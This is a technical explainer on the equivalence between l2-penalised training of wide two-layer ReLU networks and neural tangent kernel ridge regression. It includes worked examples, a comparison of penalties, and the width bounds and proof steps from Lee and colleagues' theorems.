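# When training a ReLU network with an l2 penalty matches ridge regression with the neural tangent kernel, and how wide the network must be

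## The network, the kernel and the claim that they agree

Neural networks and kernel methods are two ways of fitting a function to labelled examples. Training a network means changing its weights in many small steps, and in general no formula gives the final weights. Kernel ridge regression, a kernel method, only requires solving one linear system, so its predictions have a closed form. In 2018 and 2019, theorists proved that a sufficiently wide network trained from random weights makes almost exactly the same predictions as a kernel method. The kernel, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), depends on the network's architecture and the distribution of its initial weights, but not on the labels.

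Those first results concerned training with no penalty on the weights. Practitioners often use one, most commonly an l2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. *Generalized Leverage Score Sampling for Neural Networks* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2020) extended the equivalence to networks trained with an l2 penalty and kernel ridge regression, under conditions on the size of the penalty, the training time, the data and the number of hidden units.

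### The network and its training

The data are n inputs x_1, …, x_n, each a vector of d numbers, with numerical labels y_1, …, y_n that form the vector Y. The two-layer network computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), with σ(s) = max(0, s).

The function σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Hidden unit r takes the inner product of its weight vector w_r with the input. If the product is positive, the unit is "on" for that input and outputs the product. Otherwise it outputs zero. The width, m, is the number of hidden units. Before training, the entries of every w_r are drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and each output sign a_r is set to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Training changes only the hidden weights, so the signs stay fixed. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) analysed this network in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, and Lee and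 colleagues use the same set-up. Even for this very small model, the training problem is neither convex nor smooth.

Training minimises the squared loss ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² plus the penalty ½ λ Σ_r ‖w_r‖², where λ is the penalty strength. One step of gradient descent with step size η replaces w_r by

(1 − ηλ) w_r + η (a_r/√m) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) 1{w_r·x_i ≥ 0} x_i,

where the indicator 1{…} equals one if the unit is on for x_i and zero if it is off. The sum is the ordinary step towards a better fit. The factor 1 − ηλ shrinks every weight vector slightly each time, hence the common name weight decay. An anchored penalty, ½ λ Σ_r ‖w_r − w_r(0)‖², would instead pull each vector back to its own initial value. The difference is large, because a Gaussian vector in d dimensions starts at a distance of about √d from zero.

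Most of the proofs use gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a differential equation in continuous time t. (The objective that Lee and colleagues print lacks the square on the loss, but their proofs differentiate the squared version.)

### Kernel ridge regression

A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, z) of two inputs whose matrix of values on any finite set of points has no negative eigenvalue. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build kernels from a feature map φ, which turns an input into a longer, possibly infinite, list of numbers. Then K(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z), and the model φ(x)·β is linear in its parameters β however nonlinear φ is in x. Ridge regression chooses the β that minimises

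½ Σ_i (φ(x_i)·β − y_i)² + ½ λ‖β‖².

At the minimum the gradient vanishes, which gives λβ = Σ_i (y_i − φ(x_i)·β) φ(x_i). So β is a combination Σ_i α_i φ(x_i) of the training features, with α_i = (y_i − φ(x_i)·β)/λ. Let H be the kernel matrix, the n by n table of values K(x_i, x_j). Substituting the combination back into the definition of α_i leaves the linear system (H + λI)α = Y, and the predictions on the training inputs are

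u* = H(H + λI)^(-1) Y.

At a new input x, the prediction is Σ_i α_i K(x, x_i), which equals k(x)ᵀ(H + λI)^(-1) Y, where k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and the training inputs. Neither formula contains the feature map, so having infinitely many features adds no computation.

Ridge regression multiplies the component of Y along each eigenvector of H by μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The fit therefore leaves a component almost unchanged when μ is far above λ and nearly removes it when μ is far below λ.

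### The tangent kernel of the two-layer network

Nothing in the network looks like a fixed feature map. The connection appears in the motion of the predictions during training. Let u_i(t) be the network's prediction on x_i at time t, and leave out the penalty for now. By the chain rule, u_i changes at a rate equal to the inner product of its gradient with the velocity of the weights, and under gradient flow that velocity is a sum of the gradients of all n predictions, each weighted by its current error. Hence

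du/dt = H(t)(Y − u(t)),

where H(t), the empirical kernel, holds the inner products between the gradients of f at x_i and at x_j. For the two-layer network the gradient with respect to w_r is (a_r/√m) 1{w_r·x ≥ 0} x. The signs square to one, and what remains is

H_ij(t) = (x_i·x_j) × (the share of hidden units that are on for both x_i and x_j).

This equation is exact at every width, but it is hard to use because H(t) changes as the weights change. In this network, H(t) can change only when a hidden unit switches on or off for some training input. The activation pattern is the record of which units are on for which inputs, and much of the theory consists of counting how many of its entries can flip.

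At the start the weight vectors point in uniformly random directions, so the expected share is a matter of plane geometry. Take two inputs x and z at angle θ and project w_r onto the plane that contains them. The unit is on for x if the projection falls in one half-plane and on for z if it falls in another, and the two half-planes overlap in a wedge of angle π − θ out of a full 2π. The neural tangent kernel of the network is therefore

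K(x, z) = x·z (π − θ)/(2π).

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses the same closed form. It equals 1/2 when a unit vector is paired with itself, because half of all random units are active for any given input.

The formula for a ReLU network's tangent kernel depends on the architecture, the scaling and which weights are trained, so other sources give different formulas. Petersen and Zech, for instance, get one proportional to sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ because they also train the output weights and scale the layers so that those weights dominate the kernel as the width grows.

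### An example with two inputs

Two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, with labels 1 and −1, illustrate most of the theory. Their inner product is 1/2, and a random hidden unit is active for both with probability (π − π/3)/(2π) = 1/3. So H has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it. Its eigenvalues are 2/3, with eigenvector (1, 1), and 1/3, with eigenvector (1, −1). The smallest eigenvalue, written Λ0 throughout, is therefore 1/3, and the label vector is its eigenvector.

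A finite-width network has H(0) instead of H. The diagonal entries of H(0) typically differ from 1/2 by about 0.05 with 100 hidden units and by about 0.005 with 10,000. As is usual for averages, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of units.

Suppose the kernel stayed fixed at H and the network's output started at zero. Without a penalty, the predictions would follow u(t) = (1 − e^(−t/3)) Y and come within one per cent of the labels at about t = 14. If both labels were 1, the exponent would be −2t/3 and training would take half as long. Arora and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Analysis*, prove that training speed depends on the labels in this way in general when the initial weights are small and the network is wide. On two-class subsets of the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR, they found that true labels line up with the top eigenvectors much better than random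 labels do, which explains why networks take longer to fit random labels.

With a ridge of λ = 0.1, the labels shrink by the factor (1/3)/(1/3 + 0.1), so the predictions at the two training inputs are about 0.77 and −0.77. The coefficients α are about 2.31 and −2.31, and they determine the prediction at any other input. Halfway between the two inputs, the prediction is zero by symmetry. At a unit vector 30 degrees beyond the first input, and so at right angles to the second, it is about 0.83, slightly more than at the first input.

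### The equivalence without a penalty

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). They proved that the empirical kernel of a randomly initialized, fully connected network of any depth converges to a fixed limit as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, and that it stays at that limit over any finite training time. With squared loss, the network's function then obeys the same linear differential equation as kernel regression. The theorem on training assumes a twice-differentiable activation function, which excludes ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues remark that this smoothness does not seem strictly necessary. Du and colleagues covered two-layer ReLU networks at finite width and for unlimited training time. In their proof, the gap between H(0) and H and the later drift of H(t) are both of order 1/√m, and the squared training error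 falls at least as fast as e^(−Λ0 t).

In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) bound the distance between a finite trained network and the kernel predictor at a new input, which neither result above does. They train all layers of a ReLU network with L hidden layers of equal width, for unlimited time, and compare its prediction at a unit-norm test point with the kernel regression value k(x)ᵀH^(-1)Y. Once the width exceeds some polynomial in n, L, 1/Λ0, 1/κ and log(1/δ), the two differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The output multiplier κ is a small factor that scales down the network's output. It is needed because a network with random weights makes random predictions before training, whereas kernel regression starts from zero.

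All these proofs depend on the factor 1/√m in front of the network. With this factor, each weight vector moves only a distance of order 1/√m, which is too little to flip many activations, but the m small movements together still change the output enough to fit the labels. Researchers call this the lazy regime. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, think the name is misleading because, in their experiments, the changes in individual hidden units vanish as width grows but the combined size of those changes does not.

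Networks of ordinary size can behave somewhat differently from the infinite-width limit. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *On Exact Computation*, an 11-layer convolutional network with 1,024 channels classified 82.9 per cent of test images correctly, against 77.4 per cent for the exact kernel of its infinitely wide counterpart. Neither experiment used weight decay.

### What a penalty changes, and what it means to match

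Without a penalty, the network and kernel regression both fit the labels, so they agree on the training inputs and only a comparison of their predictions on other inputs is informative. With a penalty, a theorem about training predictions alone is also informative, because the target u* differs from Y and the network has to fall short of the labels by the right amount in every direction. In the two-input example with λ = 0.1, the network has to keep 77 per cent of the label vector (1, −1), but it would have to keep 87 per cent of the vector (1, 1) if the labels had been equal.

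For a model linear in its parameters, gradient descent with a penalty λ > 0 reaches the ridge solution from any starting point. Petersen and Zech show that without the penalty, gradient descent never removes the part of the initial parameters that has no effect on the training predictions, and this part can still alter predictions at new inputs.

Because the ReLU network is not linear in its weights, the proofs of equivalence need the weights to stay near their initial values, but weight decay pulls them towards zero. An anchored penalty avoids this conflict. According to *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026), in the kernel regime it equals the squared kernel norm of the change in the network's output, so penalising the weights is equivalent to penalising the function. This no longer holds once the network learns features. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*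 (2026) studies ordinary l2 decay in two-homogeneous networks, where doubling all trained weights quadruples the output. It finds that decay leaves a training error of the ridge kind and also directly shrinks the empirical kernel. In the network with fixed output signs, however, the empirical kernel depends only on which units are on, so shrinking all hidden weights by a common factor leaves H(t) unchanged. Decay can still do harm here, but only by making it easier for units to switch on or off.

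Lee and colleagues state the match for the training data and for a single test input. On the training data, the vector of the network's n predictions at a time T lies within Euclidean distance ε of u*. At a test input, the network's prediction at time T lies within ε of the ridge prediction. Each statement holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initial weights, with the data fixed. The test version multiplies the output by a small κ in both problems, so κ²H replaces H in the ridge formula for u*. A further theorem covers the training data when the initial weights come from a distribution based on leverage scores, which measure how much a possible hidden unit contributes to the kernel matrix.

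The theorems describe a network whose training stops at time T. Up to logarithmic factors, T is 1/Λ0 for the training statement, where κ = 1, and 1/(κ²Λ0) for the test statement. The theorems do not show that the network has reached a minimum of its penalised loss by then, or cover what happens if training continues. They also cap λ at a level that falls as the width grows. The example uses λ = 0.1 to keep the arithmetic easy to read, but the theorems do not allow that value at every width.

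### What the data must satisfy

Lee and colleagues assume that the labels are bounded by a constant, that all training and test inputs have length one, and that Λ0 is positive. Bounded labels keep the initial error at order √n, which limits how far the weights have to move. A single very large label would violate this bound, but rescaling the labels and the tolerance ε together restores it. The unit length is mostly a convenience. Du and colleagues note that inputs with lengths between two positive constants would also work, but the required width would then depend on the ratio of the constants.

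The condition on Λ0 is the restrictive one. If two inputs are identical, H has two identical rows and Λ0 = 0. No function can fit both inputs if their labels differ. Duplicates with the same label don't make the learning problem invalid, and the ridge formula still works because H + λI is invertible, but every bound with Λ0 in a denominator becomes void. Two inputs that differ only in length, such as x and 2x, also make Λ0 = 0 in a network without bias terms, and scaling them to unit length turns them into duplicates.

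Du and colleagues prove that Λ0 is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel, a condition that also excludes opposite vectors, x and −x. One opposite pair is harmless because the kernel value between the two vectors is zero, but several pairs together can make Λ0 zero. Because σ(s) − σ(−s) = s, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x at any width. Suppose six unit inputs are equally spaced around a circle and labelled 1 and −1 in turn. No linear function produces the required differences, so no network of this form can fit the labels, and the label vector is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue zero. Jacot and colleagues prove that their limiting kernel is positive definite on the whole unit sphere, but their network has bias terms and trains every layer. Appending a constant coordinate to each input before scaling it to length one removes the problem here too, since distinct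 inputs can then no longer be parallel or opposite. *Convergence rates for gradient descent* (2021) likewise obtains positive eigenvalues from distinctness alone, in its setting, for any piecewise affine activation that is not itself affine.

Near-duplicate inputs satisfy the assumption but can still make the bounds useless. The diagonal entries of H are 1/2, so its smallest eigenvalue, Λ0, cannot exceed 1/2. For two unit inputs separated by a small angle θ, Λ0 is roughly θ/(2π). It is about 0.003 at one degree, compared with 1/3 at 60 degrees. St-Arnaud and colleagues point out that the separation between inputs can change as a data set grows, and that Λ0 may then approach zero.

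## How an l2 penalty on the weights becomes a ridge term

Training penalizes the hidden weights, but the ridge formula contains only the kernel, the labels and λ. The two are connected through the effect of weight decay on the network's output. In the two-layer ReLU network, weight decay shrinks every prediction at the relative rate λ, and the same shrinkage term appears in the gradient flow equation for ridge regression.

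### The effect of weight decay on a prediction

Under gradient flow, weight decay adds −λw_r to the velocity of each weight vector. By the chain rule, its inner product with the gradient (a_r/√m) 1{w_r·x ≥ 0} x, summed over the units, is the rate at which weight decay changes f(x):

−(λ/√m) Σ_r a_r (w_r·x) 1{w_r·x ≥ 0} = −λ f(x).

The equality holds because the ReLU satisfies σ(s) = sσ'(s). The derivative σ' is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so multiplying it by s gives back the ReLU. Lee and colleagues use this identity to derive the network's training equation. The equation is exact at every width, for every input, including those outside the training set, and however far the weights have moved. It still holds when a unit switches on or off, because the unit's output is zero at that moment and f has no jump.

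Multiplying all hidden weights by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, a property called homogeneity of degree one. A gradient descent step with weight decay first multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, which on its own multiplies every prediction by the same factor. For a network whose output scales as the D-th power of the weights, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* derives the term −Dλf(x) from Euler's identity for homogeneous functions. The network here has D = 1, and training several layers raises D.

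The leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, also has this property, but few other activation functions do. The hyperbolic tangent, for example, is 0.96 at s = 2, while sσ'(s) is only 0.14, so weight decay at first has little effect on a unit that is close to saturation. According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, biases and normalisation layers generally break the identity as well. The identity still holds for a two-layer network with a hidden bias if training changes the bias and the penalty includes it, because the bias is then just the weight on a constant input coordinate. It fails if the penalty leaves the bias out.

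### Two flows of the same form

Adding the decay term to the equation for unpenalised training gives the network's flow on the training inputs:

du/dt = H(t)(Y − u) − λu.

In kernel ridge regression, gradient flow moves the parameters β with velocity Σ_i (y_i − u_i) φ(x_i) − λβ. Each prediction φ(x)·β is linear in β, so the second part of the velocity contributes −λφ(x)·β, which is −λ times the prediction. No homogeneity is needed. The kernel flow is therefore

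du/dt = H(Y − u) − λu.

The two equations differ in the kernel, which is H(t) for the network and H for ridge regression. They also differ in the starting point, which is a random function for the network and zero for kernel regression. At an input x outside the training set, the kernel prediction changes at the rate k(x)ᵀ(Y − u) − λf(x), and the network's equation has the same form but with a kernel that changes during training. The proofs of Lee and colleagues consist largely of bounding the differences in kernel and starting point.

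An error in the kernel matters more with a penalty than without one. If the empirical kernel stayed fixed at an invertible matrix Ĥ slightly different from H, training without a penalty would still fit the labels, and the error would affect only the speed of convergence and the predictions at other inputs. With a penalty, the training predictions would converge to Ĥ(Ĥ + λI)^(-1)Y, the ridge solution for the wrong kernel. For example, if the two inputs at 60 degrees have labels 1 and −1, 30 per cent of the hidden units might be on for both inputs instead of the expected third, a typical deviation with 100 units. If the diagonal entries are exactly 1/2, the eigenvalue for (1, −1) is then 0.35 instead of 0.333. With λ = 0.1, the training predictions converge to 77.8 per cent of the label vector instead of the 76.9 per cent given by the exact kernel, and longer training does not remove this small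 error.

### The solution, one eigenvector at a time

The kernel flow is a linear equation with constant coefficients, and it splits into separate equations along the eigenvectors of H. Let μ_i be the i-th eigenvalue, c_i(t) the component of the predictions along its eigenvector, and y_i for the moment the component of the labels Y along it. Then

dc_i/dt = μ_i (y_i − c_i) − λc_i = μ_i y_i − (μ_i + λ) c_i,

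and the solution is

c_i(t) = [μ_i/(μ_i + λ)] y_i (1 − e^(−(μ_i + λ)t)) + c_i(0) e^(−(μ_i + λ)t).

The i-th component of the predictions converges at rate μ_i + λ to μ_i/(μ_i + λ) times the label component y_i, as the ridge formula requires. The penalty lowers this limit and speeds up convergence to it. Starting from zero, the component initially moves at speed μ_i y_i, which does not depend on λ, so training with and without the penalty looks alike at first and differs later. The slowest direction has rate Λ0 + λ, and Lee and colleagues prove accordingly that the distance between the kernel predictions and u* falls at least as fast as e^(−(Λ0 + λ)t).

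In the two-input example with labels 1 and −1, only the eigenvalue 1/3 matters. With λ = 0.1, the prediction at the first input converges to 0.77 at rate 0.433. At t = 1 this prediction is 0.27 with the penalty and 0.28 without it, and at t = 5 the values are 0.68 and 0.81. The predictions come within one per cent of their limits at about t = 10.6 with the penalty and t = 13.8 without it.

Labels of 1 and 0 involve both eigenvectors, because (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The ridge shrinks the first part to 87 per cent of its size and the second to 77 per cent. Adding them gives predictions of 0.82 and 0.05. The ridge does more than scale the labels down, since the second input has label zero but gets a slightly positive prediction. This happens because the kernel links it to the first input, whose label is positive.

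Even after training converges, u* differs from Y because weight decay balances the push from the remaining error, so that H(Y − u*) = λu*. With labels 1 and −1, the remaining error at the first input is 0.23. It pushes the prediction up at a rate of 0.23/3 = 0.077, and decay pulls it down at 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.077. At any other input x, the prediction converges to f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(Y − u*)/λ, which is the ridge prediction.

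The solution also covers the degenerate case Λ0 = 0. Along an eigenvector with μ_i = 0, the target is zero, a kernel model that starts from zero stays at zero, and any initial component decays at rate λ. Lee and colleagues assume a positive Λ0 because their network must get close to u* in time of order 1/Λ0, before weight decay moves the weights far.

### The anchored penalty

An anchored penalty also produces a ridge term, but the argument does not use the form of the activation function. Let φ(x) now stand for the gradient of the output at x with respect to all trained weights, evaluated before training. Let f_0 be the initial function, u(0) its values on the training inputs, and Δ the change in the weights since the start. As long as the weights move little, the network stays close to its linearisation f_0(x) + φ(x)·Δ. With the linearised network, the training objective is

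½ Σ_i (φ(x_i)·Δ − (y_i − f_0(x_i)))² + ½ λ‖Δ‖².

This is ridge regression with Δ as the parameter vector and Y − u(0) as the labels. Its solution is

f(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)ᵀ(H + λI)^(-1)(Y − u(0)),

where H and k(x) are, strictly speaking, the finite network's initial kernel values. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, state the correspondence in one sentence: a ridge in the kernel problem corresponds to an anchored penalty on the network.

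The equality between ‖Δ‖² and a squared kernel norm takes only a short calculation. Gradient descent keeps Δ in the span of the training gradients, so Δ = Σ_i α_i φ(x_i) for some coefficients α. The training predictions then change by v = Hα, and

‖Δ‖² = αᵀHα = vᵀH^(-1)v,

which is the squared kernel norm of the change in the function. In the two-input example, moving the predictions from zero to (0.77, −0.77) costs 3.55 in this norm. Moving them to (0.77, 0.77) costs half as much, because the eigenvalue is twice as large. The unequal shrinkage in the ridge formula comes from this difference in cost.

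*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* examines whether anything singles out the anchored penalty among its alternatives. Its limit for small λ, which is the solution that unpenalised gradient flow finds, does not, because adding any non-negative quadratic function of the change in the training predictions to ‖Δ‖² leaves that limit the same. The paper shows that the only continuous penalties that meet two further requirements are multiples of vᵀH^(-1)v. The first requirement is that the penalty on a change depends only on the change's geometry as measured by the kernel. The second is that the penalties on changes at right angles in that geometry add up, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The square of vᵀH^(-1)v meets the first requirement but not the second, so the weight given to the result depends on how natural one finds the second. The paper assumes smooth activation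 functions, although the identity for ‖Δ‖² needs only a fixed gradient φ.

Let W be the vector of all trained weights, and split the linearised network's output into φ(x)·W and a fixed remainder b(x) = f_0(x) − φ(x)·W(0). Weight decay acts only on the first part, so the solution is ridge regression on the labels minus b, with b(x) added back to the prediction at x. For the ReLU network with fixed output signs, homogeneity gives φ(x)·W(0) = f_0(x), so b is zero and the solution reduces to plain ridge regression on Y. For a hyperbolic tangent network with the same initial weights, b is a random function whose size does not shrink as the width grows, so weight decay removes only part of the network's initial randomness.

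### What remains of the initial function

The initial function f_0 is comparable in size to labels of ±1. With Gaussian initialisation, its output at an input of length one has variance 1/2, so its values are typically around ±0.7. The following table shows how much of f_0 remains in the fully trained, linearised ReLU network.

| Penalty | On the training inputs, along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ | At another input x |
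|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | f_0(x) − k(x)ᵀH^(-1)u(0) |
| Anchored | the fraction λ/(μ + λ) | f_0(x) − k(x)ᵀ(H + λI)^(-1)u(0) |
| Weight decay | nothing | nothing |

Suppose the untrained network in the two-input example outputs 0.5 and −0.5. Training with the anchored penalty at λ = 0.1 leaves 23 per cent of this initial output, so the prediction at the first input is 0.88 instead of 0.77. If the initial outputs had been −0.5 and 0.5, the prediction would have been 0.65. Adlam and Pennington note that regression with random features usually sets the initial output to zero, because it only adds variance to the test predictions. For a network, one can subtract the initial output or start from two identical copies whose outputs cancel. The anchored penalty then gives ridge regression on Y itself.

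Weight decay removes f_0 on its own, which makes it look like the better choice on this count, but it removes different parts of f_0 at very different speeds. On the training inputs, the initial component along each eigenvector decays at the rate μ_i + λ. The part of the weights that does not affect the training predictions decays only at the rate λ, and it contributes exactly the expression that the table gives for unpenalised training at another input.

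With λ = 0.1, this contribution falls to one per cent of its initial size at t = 46. But Lee and colleagues require λ to be at most about 1/√m. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with a million hidden units would need λ to be at most 0.001, and at that value the same reduction would take until about t = 4,600. The training predictions in the example come within one per cent of their limit by about t = 14, when nearly 99 per cent of the contribution remains. Weight decay therefore removes little of the initial function at unseen inputs within the time that the theorems cover, which is why the theorem for test inputs, unlike the one for training inputs, needs a small output multiplier κ.

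*Canonical Regularisation* treats the removal of the initial function as a defect of plain weight decay. Even with a fixed kernel, decay towards zero biases the solution away from the one that gradient flow would find from the same start, however small λ is. The paper's example is the model f(x) = (θ_1 + θ_2)x with a single data point, x = 1 with label 1. From the start (0.8, −0.4), gradient flow ends at (1.1, −0.1), whereas a vanishing amount of weight decay eventually moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5). This shift doesn't change the model's predictions, because they depend only on the sum of the weights, but in a wide network it generally does change predictions away from the training data. That is harmful if the initial weights come from earlier training on a related task, but useful if they are random and the aim is to match kernel ridge regression from zero.

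### Noisy labels, and a proof that the weights stay close

The anchored penalty has practical uses too. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, proposed it for data in which some labels are wrong. A wide network can fit wrong labels as exactly as right ones, and a ridge term prevents an exact fit. They prove that gradient descent on the linearised network, with an initial output of zero and a small enough step size, converges to kernel ridge regression. (They write the penalty strength as λ². The formulas below use λ, as elsewhere.)

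A second method in the same paper has the same effect without an explicit penalty. It gives each training example its own trainable number b_i, fits the label with f(x_i) + √λ b_i, and discards the b_i after training. Hu and colleagues show that the linearised network's weights follow exactly the same path as under the anchored penalty. The change in the weights is always Σ_i b_i φ(x_i)/√λ, so the b_i, which fit part of each label, also determine how far the weights have moved.

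They then bound the error of the ridge predictor on clean data after training on noisy labels. For additive noise of typical size s, and a loss between 0 and 1 that grows no faster than the prediction error, the expected loss is at most

½(√λ + O(1)) √(Y_cᵀH^(-1)Y_c/n) + O(s/√λ),

plus terms that vanish as the number of examples grows. Here Y_c holds the clean labels, which the learner never sees. A larger λ reduces the noise term and increases the first term, but the first term stays small if the clean labels lie mostly along the top eigenvectors of H. To make both terms vanish, Hu and colleagues let λ grow as a small power of n. The cap on λ in the theorems of Lee and colleagues rules out ridges of the size that this guarantee against label noise calls for.

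In experiments on telling the digits 5 and 8 apart with a wide two-layer network, both methods had much lower test error than plain gradient descent and about the same error as early stopping. Their results were nearly identical, as the theory predicts. With an 11-layer convolutional network on two CIFAR classes, both again did better than plain training, but their results differed, which Hu and colleagues attribute to finite width or the noise in stochastic gradient descent. The largest test used a 34-layer residual network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with squared loss and 60 per cent of the labels corrupted. The method with extra variables reached 83.9 per cent accuracy on clean test images, against 78.7 per cent for ordinary training with early stopping. This result is good evidence for the method but not for the kernel explanation, because Hu and colleagues think this network was probably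 outside the kernel regime.

Their theorem assumes that the linearisation remains accurate during penalised training, which leaves a gap when it is applied to real networks. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025) point this out in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* and prove that the linearisation does remain accurate. For unpenalised training, the usual argument is that the training error falls exponentially to zero, so the weights move only a finite total distance. With a penalty the error does not go to zero, so they show instead that the gradient of the whole penalised objective falls exponentially. The distance the full weight vector moves from its starting point therefore stays bounded as the width grows. The difference between the network and its linearisation is of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, at all times and at every input of length at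 most one.

This result is stronger than the theorems for weight decay because it holds however long training continues, allows λ to stay fixed as the width grows, and does not need Λ0 to be positive when λ > 0. It also lets one interpret λ as the variance of the noise in the labels. If one treats the unknown function as random, with mean f_0 and covariances given by the kernel, the trained network computes the best estimate of that function from the noisy labels. However, the proof requires the derivative of the activation function to vary smoothly, which excludes the ReLU.

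## The width needed from a Gaussian start

Up to constants and powers of log(n/(εδΛ0)), the two theorems of Lee and colleagues for Gaussian initial weights have the following conditions.

| | Training inputs | One test input |
|---|---|---|
| Output multiplier κ | 1 | εΛ0/n |
| Training time T | 1/Λ0 | 1/(κ²Λ0) |
| Penalty strength λ | at most 1/√m | at most 1/√m |
| Width m | at least n^4 d/(Λ0^4 ε) | at least n^10 d/(ε^6 Λ0^10) |
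| Result at time T | the n predictions lie within distance ε of u* | the prediction lies within ε of the ridge prediction |

Both ε and the permitted probability of failure, δ, must be below 1/10.

The widths are very large. With n = 100 inputs in d = 10 dimensions, Λ0 = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula for the training inputs gives 10^14 hidden units and the formula for a test input gives 10^37. The smaller network would have 10^15 trainable weights, which take up four petabytes at four bytes each. Even for the two inputs at 60 degrees, with d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 26,000 and 10^14 units, respectively.

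These widths are sufficient, but the theorems don't rule out a match at much smaller ones. The widths also depend heavily on the data through Λ0. Halving Λ0 multiplies the width by 16 for the training inputs and by 1,024 for a test input. A NeurIPS reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper objected that Λ0 can be very small, which makes the width extremely large and the permitted λ very small, and asked for rough estimates of Λ0. The value 0.1 in the example is slightly high for 100 random directions in ten dimensions.

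The proof bounds the error in the kernel before training, then how far the weights move, and then how much this movement can change the kernel. Each bound contributes some of the powers of n, Λ0 and ε in the final formulas.

### The kernel before training

Each entry of H(0) is an average of m independent terms, one per hidden unit, each between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all n² entries, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ they all lie within about √(log(n/δ)/m) of their expected values.

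The proof needs a bound on the whole matrix H(0) − H. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is at most n times the largest entry, and it is never smaller than the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In the spectral norm, therefore,

‖H(0) − H‖ ≤ 4n √(log(n/δ)/m).

The rest of the argument requires this error to be at most Λ0/4, so that H(0) stays safely invertible. That takes a width of order n²/Λ0², which is 10^6 in the example. With the constants and the logarithm included, and δ = 0.01, it takes about 2.4 billion units. The theorems require far more width than this, mostly to control what happens during training.

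### How far a hidden unit moves

With κ = 1, the velocity of a weight vector has one part from the loss and one from weight decay. In the loss part, each training example contributes its error times a vector of length at most 1/√m. The n absolute errors add up to at most √n ‖Y − u‖, so

‖dw_r/dt‖ ≤ √(n/m) ‖Y − u‖ + λ‖w_r‖.

Before training, the distance ‖Y − u‖ is of order √n. Most of this error disappears within a time of order 1/Λ0, so the loss moves a weight vector by about n/(√m Λ0) in total. A small error remains because the predictions converge to u* rather than Y. This error continues to move the weights until time T, but the cap on λ makes its contribution negligible.

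Weight decay pulls on a vector of length about √d, so its speed is about λ√d for the whole of training. Over a time 1/Λ0 this adds up to λ√d/Λ0. With λ at its cap of 1/√m, the movement from decay is of order 1/√m, like the movement from the loss. The total is at most

ε_W ≈ (n + √d)/(√m Λ0).

At m = 10^14 in the example, this is about 10^(-4), while the weight vectors have length around 3. The bound has to hold for all m units at once, including the one with the longest initial vector, which adds a term of order √log(m/δ) to √d.

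### How many activations can flip

Small movements matter only if they switch units on or off. Suppose that no weight vector moves by more than R. Since x_i has length one, the product w_r·x_i changes by at most R, so unit r can flip for input x_i only if the product started within R of zero. Before training, the product has a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density is at most 0.4, so the probability that it starts in this range is at most 0.8R. If R is 0.01, at most about 0.8 per cent of the units can flip for a given input.

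A unit can change the entry H_ij only by flipping for x_i or x_j, which has probability at most 1.6R. Taking the Frobenius norm over n² entries gives

‖H(t) − H(0)‖ ≤ 2nR.

The trained weights depend on the data and on each other, so the units do not flip independently. The argument therefore counts the units that start in the danger zone. Whether a unit starts there depends only on its initial weights, which are independent of the other units' weights. With so many units, the actual share in the zone is very unlikely to be far above the expected share.

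Lee and colleagues take this lemma, and the bound on H(0), from Song and Yang (2019), *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*. (The printed proof of the lemma allows a change of 3R per entry, which would give 3nR and alter only the constant.) Both lemmas originate with Du and colleagues, whose version of the flip bound sums the absolute values of all n² entries and so grows as n²R. For training without a penalty, their method requires a width of order n^6/Λ0^4. Using the Frobenius norm removes a factor of n from the kernel bound, and hence n² from the width, so Song and Yang need a width of order only n^4/Λ0^4. Their width also depends on log(1/δ) rather than a power of 1/δ, because their inequalities use the independence of the hidden units.

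### Why the bounds hold until time T

The argument so far is circular. The bound on the movement of the weights assumes that the training error falls quickly. The error falls quickly if H(t) stays close to H, and H(t) stays close to H if the weights have not moved far.

Lee and colleagues avoid this circularity by using induction over time. All the bounds hold at time zero, when no weight has moved. If they hold at every moment before t, the accumulated movement up to t is at most ε_W, so the kernel is still close enough and the error has continued to fall. Therefore, no bound can be the first to fail, and all of them hold until T.

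The step from the kernel to the error uses the balance H(Y − u*) = λu*. Substituting it into the network's flow gives

du/dt = −(H(t) + λI)(u − u*) + (H(t) − H)(Y − u*).

The first term pulls the predictions towards the ridge solution u*. The second pushes them away, in proportion to the kernel error and to the distance between the labels Y and u*. Without a penalty, u* equals Y, so the second term is zero.

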